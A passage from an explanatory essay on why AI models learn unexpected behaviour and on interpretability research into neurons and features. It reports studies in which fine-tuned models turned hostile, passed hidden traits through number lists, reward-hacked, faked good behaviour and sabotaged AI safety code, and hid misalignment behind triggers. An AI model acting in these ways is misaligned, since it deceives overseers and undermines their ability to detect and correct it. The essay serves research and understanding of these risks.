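Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect isn't specific to code. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write bad advice on eight subjects, then fine-tuned copies of the model on one subject each. One copy, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Copies trained on good advice did not make such suggestions.

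Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on cartoonishly wrong advice, so the data a human checker is most likely to miss was at least as harmful as the obviously bad data. Part of the difference may be because models trained on cartoonish advice gave more absurd answers, which the grading excluded as incoherent.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the effect in all four open-weight models they tried, none larger than 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. After fine-tuning on good advice on the same subjects, the rate was never above 0.42%. This seems to conflict with *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where the only two open models consistently affected had more than 200 billion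 parameters. The difference in data probably explains much of the conflict, because that paper's main experiments used insecure code, which had a weaker effect than medical or security advice in earlier research. Vetter and colleagues used a single random seed, so their results don't show how consistent the effect is between runs.

The two lines of work also conflict on whether stopping training early can preserve the skill without the misbehaviour. In one run described in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code after 8 of 40 training steps, and was still no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. By the end of training, it completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with a threat involving a gun, while the secure-code copy wrote "end the friendship". El País reports, however, that Betley's team could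 not separate the skill from the misbehaviour by interrupting training. If stopping early does work, two developers with identical data could end up with very different models because one trained for longer.

Changing the pretraining data doesn't seem to protect models much against becoming misaligned through later fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different mixtures of text about AI. The model trained on extra text about well-behaved systems behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

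### Owls in the numbers

An expert could see that something was wrong with the data in the insecure-code experiment, but the data in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, looked harmless. The paper studies distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

Researchers instructed a copy of GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on those lists. Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* reports that this student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Students of misaligned teachers also became misaligned and encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such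 as 666.

The student was never given the instruction about owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual filter for such experiments, which keeps only answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. A text search for "owl" in the training data would therefore find nothing.

The trait does not seem to pass through a coded message in the numbers that any capable model could decode. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu* reports that the trait did not pass between models with different bases, or when researchers showed a model the numbers without training it on them. Such a message should have worked in both cases. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers in the answers destroyed the signal, so their order mattered even though it looked random.

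### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with the same parameters. After a small amount of training changes the teacher, the student takes one small gradient descent step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. This step can't point away from the change in the teacher. If the outputs reflect any of that change, the step points partly in the same direction, so the student picks up some of what the teacher learned even from unrelated inputs.

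The two-weight model from the previous section, which computes w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂, illustrates this. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights of (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (0.3, 0.1). The student learns only from the input (1, 1), for which the teacher's output is 0.4 and its own is 0. With a step size of 0.5, one step adds 0.2 to each of the student's weights. For the input (1, 0), which the student never saw, the student's output rises from 0 to 0.2, closer to the teacher's 0.3.

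Suppose the student starts at (5, −5) instead. Its output for (1, 1) is still 0, so it takes the same step. But its output for (1, 0) goes from 5 to 5.2, further from the teacher's 0.3. The training was the same in both cases, but its effect depended on where the student started.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues that shows the same thing in a small network. A teacher network is trained to recognise handwritten digits, but has spare outputs that play no part in that task. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to copy only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits, even though its training includes no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's answers about digits.

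The theorem covers only a single step, and fine-tuning a language model takes hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep pointing the same way.

### A fragile effect

The theorem also doesn't predict the size of the effect. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs less computing power because it keeps the model's own parameters fixed and trains only a small add-on. Animal preferences passed to the student most strongly when the add-on was intermediate in size. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

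The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained student models of a teacher model that favored wolves under one prompt, then tested them under others. The table gives the highest percentage of answers mentioning wolves across all the add-on sizes they tried.

| System prompt in training | Tested with "You are Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested with "You are ChatGPT" |
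|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |

All of these students were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, so the one that identified itself as ChatGPT was wrong. It also showed the most consistent preference for wolves.

Other researchers have had similar trouble. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning failed to pass on a trait in three models. Plain gradient descent also failed, even when the student matched the training data about equally well, while a method that adapts the size of each step succeeded. This counts against the theorem as an explanation of the owl result, because the theorem describes plain gradient descent steps. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that prompting a teacher to have a simple preference produced meaningful transfer in only one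 of four models, and that prompting failed to transfer a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans".

These failures make it less likely that distillation routinely spreads hidden traits, but they don't show that distillation is safe. Developers use LoRA widely, and outsiders can't tell whether the original GPT-4.1 results depended on it because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

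### Permission to cheat

The third experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), used reinforcement learning. Anthropic's researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training where those tricks earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to fake good behaviour and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although it had never been rewarded for sabotage.

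When the researchers then changed the training prompt to present the cheating as acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost every time, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This technique, called inoculation prompting, resembles Betley's control, where the user requested the code for a class. In both cases the model learns to produce the same kind of output, but the request makes that output legitimate.

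Inoculation may leave some of the misalignment in place. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini cited in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. A developer who tests only without the trigger would wrongly conclude that the model had recovered.

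Wang and colleagues got a milder result when they trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. That test covered malicious intent and illegal or unethical advice, so a model could deceive its users on other tasks and still score 0%.

### What a complete record leaves out

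A complete provenance record would have listed every flawed program, number and programming task in these experiments, but it would not have shown that the models would become hostile, favor owls or sabotage research. OpenAI's goblins were easier to trace because the word "goblin" appeared in the data.

Searching the data for sinister themes can even point to the wrong documents. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the models' internal patterns linked to misalignment. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on them did not reliably make the models misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did cause misalignment. So did the bad advice in their earlier experiment, although its creators had filtered out overtly harmful content. Vetter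 and colleagues couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

A better record could include how the data was produced. Readers who knew that the numbers came from a model instructed to love owls would have a strong hint about what a student might learn from them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared how each teacher's system prompt changed the base model's internal activity with the lasting change in the students. Across 30 students, the two changes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.63, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The students had moved about a quarter as far in the teacher's direction as the prompt moved the base model.

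Even that record might not be enough. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used numbers from a random number generator instead of a teacher model. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's stated favourite animal, using a method related to influence functions, and changed the favourite by choosing which numbers the training program skipped. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs of the same recipe, so nobody could compile a general list of suspicious numbers. Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and don't know why the method works.

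### Predicting the lesson

The training material still caused the behaviour in all three experiments. Models trained on secure code or good advice did not become hostile, and students of teachers without a favourite animal did not develop the same preference for owls. Explanations based on the data therefore pass the intervention test even though they failed the prediction test, and researchers can get better at prediction.

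Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a tool that separates a network's activity into recognisable patterns, or features. They found that several "persona features" became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The most important one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

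Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, good and bad. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad character, because that character is more likely to give such advice, and its other traits are strengthened too. This would also explain why fine-tuning on insecure code for a class was harmless, since a good teacher might write it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that the characters exist before fine-tuning. It identified a group of persona-related directions before any harmful fine-tuning and tested their role against random directions.

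The main persona feature can give an early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But a developer still has to fine-tune the model before checking this feature to find out what the model learned.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) offered a way to score a dataset before training on it. The researchers compared a model's internal activity when they told it to show a trait with its activity when they told it not to, and used the difference to find a direction for that trait. They then measured how much further the dataset's answers lay along that direction than the model's own answers. Higher scores predicted a larger shift towards the trait after fine-tuning.

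The developer has to choose the trait in advance, so a developer who never thought of owls would have no vector for them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such vectors useful at different stages of training, but it studied only four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of one model's traits applies to other models or still holds after fine-tuning.

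In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well a reader can predict what a model will learn. They assembled over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy. Each question was whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make one kind of misbehaviour clearly more common. Seventeen leading language models read 100 of the training examples and made a forecast. Their AUC (the measure used for the pneumonia models) ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

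The researchers then built a forecaster that reached 0.80. It has a language model inspect the dataset and rate how consistently and how broadly the examples push towards misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour appeared after earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning. The formula relies mostly on the breadth rating. This fits the persona explanation, because a dataset that strengthens a bad character should cause several kinds of misbehaviour at once.

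The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a test set in which the misbehaviour appeared in half the cases. That is accurate enough to help decide which datasets to examine more closely, but not to declare one safe. Chen and colleagues also used the ratings to remove suspect examples from ordinary chat data. Models trained on the filtered data did better on multiple-choice questions in most cases, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

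The forecaster learned from the results of many earlier fine-tuning runs, each on about 1,000 examples. Nobody has yet shown that it works for much larger datasets or for reinforcement learning, which is how Anthropic's model learned to sabotage.

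## Explanations from inside the network

Wang and colleagues found that persona features inside GPT-4o contributed to its bad advice, and they changed the behaviour by adjusting those features. Mechanistic explanations like this can answer questions that the objective and the data leave open. For example, two ways of adding numbers can fit the same training text equally well, and a model may use one while describing the other.

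To explain how the parts of a network work together, researchers first have to decide what the parts are. Neurons are the obvious choice, but for several years much of the field thought they were too muddled to study directly.

### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is one of the small units that make up a layer, and its activation is the number it passes on. To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run thousands of inputs through the network and look at what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. Researchers can also silence any neuron and see what changes, as Anthropic notes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*.

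Some neurons are easy to label. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model designed so that only a few neurons are active at once. One of its neurons responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. In ordinary models, many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *DUNE* (2026) reports that one neuron in a small version of Google's Gemma responds both to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model Google developed in 2014, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

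The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts, including "dog", "apple" and "heart".

An example with two neurons and five concepts shows how this works and when it fails. The two neurons' activations give a point on a graph, with the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. Each concept has a direction from the centre, spaced 72 degrees apart: dog at 0°, apple at 72°, heart at 144°, and two more. To check for a concept, a later layer measures how far the point lies in that concept's direction. If the input contains only a dog, the reading is 1 for dog, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and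 −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly detects only the dog. But if the input contains both a dog and a heart, their readings fall to 0.19 each, while the reading for apple, which lies between them, is 0.62. The later layer then misses the dog and the heart and wrongly detects an apple.

The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Most concepts are absent from any given passage, and a layer with thousands of neurons has room for a huge number of directions that barely interfere, so superposition seemed a useful thing for a network to learn. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, while superposition is one hypothesis about why it happens.

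### A dictionary of features

If networks use superposition, looking at one neuron at a time is a bad way to understand them. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. The items are called features, and ideally each one represents a single concept. Training minimises:

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

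The first term makes the description accurate. The second makes it short, and λ (lambda) determines how much shortness matters.

In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would learn five features, one for each direction. An input containing only an apple gives a point at 72°. The autoencoder can describe this point as apple at strength 1, or just as accurately as dog and heart at strength 1.62 each. The second description has a total strength of 3.24, so the penalty favours the first. The shortest description is usually a good guess when concepts are rare, but the penalty would still favour apple if the input had really contained a strong dog and a strong heart.

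In 2024, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned the feature up far beyond its normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The result of this intervention would be hard to explain if they had labeled the feature incorrectly.

Labels often do worse on the prediction test. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for rules describing which tokens activate the units of a sparse autoencoder. It found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen units, but only 26% passed a test on examples not used to form the rule. According to the paper, this is because a rule usually describes only the core of what a unit responds to.

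### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To explain an output, researchers need to know how the network's features affect one another, as well as what those features are. This means finding the circuit, which consists of the features or neurons involved in a behaviour and the connections between them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced part of the model with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation instead of describing its activations. This let them see which features strengthened which others on a single prompt. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features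 for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also found that the model uses two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum, and the other works out only its last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for instance, only 95 ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

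The model learned to describe addition from text in which people explain carrying, and it learned to add from text containing sums, where any method that gives the right digits lowers the loss. But nobody could have predicted the model's method from the objective and the data, and the model's own account of it was wrong. Other research has found similar arithmetic in single neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work that identified small sets of neurons that detect, for example, whether a number falls in a certain range.

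Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those the researchers say they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method is therefore good for discovering how a model can produce an answer, but it can't be relied on to explain a particular answer.

People can also come up with plausible but wrong explanations for AI systems other than language models. A 2026 study in *Nature* by researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional includes a car that stopped near a traffic cone, but not because of the cone. A passenger would naturally assume the cone was the reason. One could test that explanation by removing the cone from the recorded scene and rerunning the driving model to see whether the car still stopped.

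In Yascha Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses to reach a decision. A driving model could contain a working cone detector that had no effect on the brakes, so finding that the network had detected the cone would not be enough to explain its decision.

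### The cat, the car and the V

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. His own earlier work had helped to create the view he was criticising. At OpenAI he co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and in 2023 he started a project to label a language model's neurons automatically, with poor results. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

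Cammarata's first piece of evidence is the cat-and-car neuron. In a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, he writes that he had seen its images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common. He decided that the neuron responds to a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

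This is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it covers the pool table and also rules things out. However, Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. A neuron that responds more to a cat than to an equally pointed drawing has learned something about cats, so it is more than a simple detector of V shapes.

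*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. At the time, Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah thought the network was storing the feature there so that later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

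He thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training, each related to an earlier one. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, though "iy" and "do it yourself" would look like an arbitrary pair to someone who saw only the finished neuron. Presumably, later layers already used the signal for "diy", so training could reuse it for the full phrase.

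In another model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters and to some Bengali. The strings turned out to be encoded web addresses. When he decoded them, he found words beginning with "pr". The explanation is convincing because anyone can decode the addresses and check. Looser connections are harder to judge, since an imaginative person can link almost any two things. A useful control would be to mix inputs from several unrelated neurons and see how often people, or the AI tools that now do much of this work, find a single meaning for the mixture.

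### The retrained image model

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from an experiment on InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, which other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret.

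This counts against superposition as the explanation for the original mess. If the network had packed unrelated concepts together because it lacked room, an equally large network trained on the same data should have had the same problem. Cammarata blames weak tools for examining the later layers and flaws in the architecture that kept those layers from learning properly.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks will combine unrelated concepts more. He reports that their neurons instead covered broader concepts. For example, a single neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while in a larger network separate neurons responded to particular kinds.

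*Complete or Sparse* (2026), a theoretical paper from the same month, fits only part of this. It assumes that the world consists of distinct concepts, few of which are present at once. It proves that if a network has enough neurons and their activations can't be negative, the best code gives individual neurons single meanings. If the network has too few neurons, the best code spreads each concept over several of them, much as in superposition. Cammarata's small networks apparently didn't spread concepts this way. They may not have reached the theoretical optimum, or the concepts in photographs may be less distinct than the theory assumes, because "sports car" and "van" can merge into "car" with little loss. Superposition could therefore still matter in networks that have to store many unrelated facts.

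### Ninety per cent of what?

The essay's most quoted figures are for Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is either the positive or the negative end of a neuron's activity. In many recent language models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, so it can be negative as well as positive. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by this output and adds the result to the signal passing through the model. A negative output therefore has the opposite effect from a positive one, and the two may occur in unrelated contexts. If positive outputs occur in text about cookery and negative ones in text about contract law, each pole has one role but the neuron has two.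 Even without this complication, the share of neurons in which *both* poles pass would be lower than 90%, and it would be 81% if the poles were independent.

Many reports compare the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. Mowshowitz objects that this is not a like-for-like comparison, and the two figures differ in almost every way.

| Estimate | Model | Unit | Standard | Share that passed |
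|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation by GPT-4 captures over half the variation in the neuron's activity | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with related offshoots | About 90% |

The standard in the first row comes from *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which reports that 5,203 neurons met it. An explanation could identify a neuron's main function and still fail this test by predicting its activations poorly, especially the weaker ones.

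Hindustan Times reports the 70% figure, which is the fairest comparison available because it is for the same model. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. But the test was easier than the one behind the 1.7% figure, so the rise reflects both better tools and a lower standard. Nobody has published the share that would pass the 2023 test with today's tools.

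Researchers also have to choose what counts as one job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria they use for a unit with a single meaning: it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists being split into smaller components. A unit can meet one of these and fail another. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The criticism seems fair, since Cammarata recommends treating a neuron's two or three meanings as belonging together.

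Cammarata acknowledges most of this. He writes that the audits are preliminary and that the figure depends on where researchers set thresholds, particularly for weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. He removed the overall figure at one stage but put it back because early readers wanted a rough number.

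### The companion paper

The technical paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November 2026. It tested whether neurons are useful units for explaining a language model. All five authors, including Cammarata, are from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the essay, so their results don't directly check the 90% figure.

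First, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. From a starting loss of 2, for example, that increase would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to about 12.8%. Most of what neurons contribute to text prediction therefore comes from their strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

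They then traced what caused each neuron to activate and what its output did, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had only one mode or one dominant mode. This is a better way to count a neuron's roles than comparing the texts that activate it, because it depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. The paper still describes some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic", including one that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

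Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because "mountains" would also be enough to distinguish many passages about Colorado from random ones.
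- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
- A model used the description to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would probably fail this test, but one that covered only a neuron's main mode could pass.

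The descriptions therefore pass prediction and intervention tests, which researchers in this field often don't run on their labels. However, the results are for strong activations, and they come from a company with a commercial interest in them.

More independent support came on 23 November from two researchers at Anthropic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But the software is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

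Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different contexts. They also found that researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons tended to represent related concepts.

Circuits built from neurons can work well too. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* describes one for subject–verb agreement, the rule that makes "keys" take "are" and "key" take "is". This circuit was about as compact and as faithful to the model as circuits built from the features of a sparse autoencoder. If that holds for other behaviours, researchers may often not need the autoencoder, which introduces errors of its own.

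### What the critics dispute

Some early reactions were ecstatic. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, whom he lists as an OpenAI employee, wondering whether the day was among the most important in the history of deep learning. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, thought it might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". OpenAI had recently held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, though that doesn't make the praise insincere. Mowshowitz also quotes an observer who noticed that much of the praise came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while specialists called the work merely fine.

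Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Both comments appear in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now that Goodfire has published its tests.

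Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because researchers might name most of a model's neurons and still be able to explain very few of its outputs. The label on the "John" neuron identifies the word it promotes, but not how the model connected the question with that neuron or which other neurons determined the answer. The Dallas circuit does explain an output, but Lindsey and colleagues found such explanations for only about a quarter of their prompts. Hilton's number is a judgement about understanding as a whole, and without an agreed unit of understanding, nobody can check it the way they can check a neuron's label.

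Guaranteeing that researchers have missed nothing would be even harder. Nanda calls the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers will struggle to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

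The example is a joke, but the arithmetic supports Nanda's point. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, yet its 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Researchers also can't safely skip pairs that seem unrelated. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined 120 pairs of units in a sparse autoencoder. For some, a language model could find no connection between the units, yet the tokens that activated both formed a clear concept. For six pairs, the shared tokens had no describable pattern.

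Weak activations are another possible gap. Removing most of them does little harm to performance on average, but a developer who wants to rule out sabotage cares about the rare exceptions. The 2–4% of poles that nobody yet understands could matter for the same reason. In a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Olah, who now leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has suggested that much of what happens in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions a more basic assumption, that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

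Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered the essay with a parable and did not accept its conclusions, according to IBTimes UK. Mowshowitz got the impression that the work slightly lowered Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk. Mowshowitz himself thinks the research is solid and important but doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved.

Cammarata has since said that some people took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. But he gives a reason to expect a fuller picture, comparing a network to a jigsaw puzzle in which each piece that researchers place limits what the others can be. On this view, mapping a whole network might be easier than searching it for "deception", which is probably made up of many finer parts. Larger models should help because their neurons are more specialised.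 Cammarata calls the last step of his argument, that such mapping might be most of what the field needs, "highly speculative".

To test a map of a model's neurons, researchers could secretly train a harmful habit into the model and give it to a team that has the map but hasn't seen the training data. If such teams regularly found the habit without knowing what to look for, the maps would be useful for detecting unknown problems. Even then, a team that found no problems in another model could not be sure it had none.

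## Whether inscrutability is the developer's choice

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that the opacity of AI comes mainly from the people who control a system. In his view, experts who say they can't understand an algorithm pay too much attention to its mechanism and too little to who built it, what its builders wanted from it and why they thought it was good enough to use. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, treat opacity as a technical problem that better tools might solve.

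### Kroll's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. People build software for a purpose.
2. Before they put it to use, someone decides, at least informally, that it is fit for that purpose.
3. That person has reasons for the decision, such as design documents and test results, and other people can ask to see them.
4. Therefore no system is wholly inscrutable.
5. Any opacity that remains results from choices by the people who control the system.

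Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without following its calculations. Reviewers can study the design, including which alternatives the makers rejected and why. They can also measure its effects on people, as journalists did when they found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Outsiders often have to rely on measurement, because the people who most need the design records usually can't get them.

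In one of Kroll's examples, a lender's model learns that well-dressed borrowers are more likely to repay. The correlation may be real, since clothes reflect income, but buying a suit doesn't make anyone creditworthy. Kroll thinks a proper review should reject such a model. The reviewers would need to find out that it relies on clothing, though they wouldn't need to understand every calculation. Finding this out can be difficult without a readable model, as the pneumonia researchers found with asthma.

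Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level", but calls this barrier illusory. Developers create it when they apply a learning method to data without working out what the results should capture, and they could often overcome it with careful experiments or new data. He calls it malpractice to deploy a system without adequate grounds for trusting it. A mistake counts as malpractice only if the people in control could have avoided the bad outcome by acting more responsibly, and Kroll admits that hardly anyone had worked out what counts as responsible enough.

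Amodei could accept that no system is *wholly* inscrutable, since Anthropic knows what it built Claude for and which tests it ran. His complaint is that the mechanism is opaque, and the dispute is over whether developers choose that opacity.

The pneumonia researchers had a choice, and they gave up some accuracy for a readable model. A company that wants to offer a chatbot has no readable model of similar ability to choose instead. It can decide not to release the chatbot, so it is responsible for putting an opaque system into use, and Kroll's conclusion is right about that decision. But the conclusion is too strong about the opacity itself, because the company can't release the same system without it.

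### Models with no single purpose

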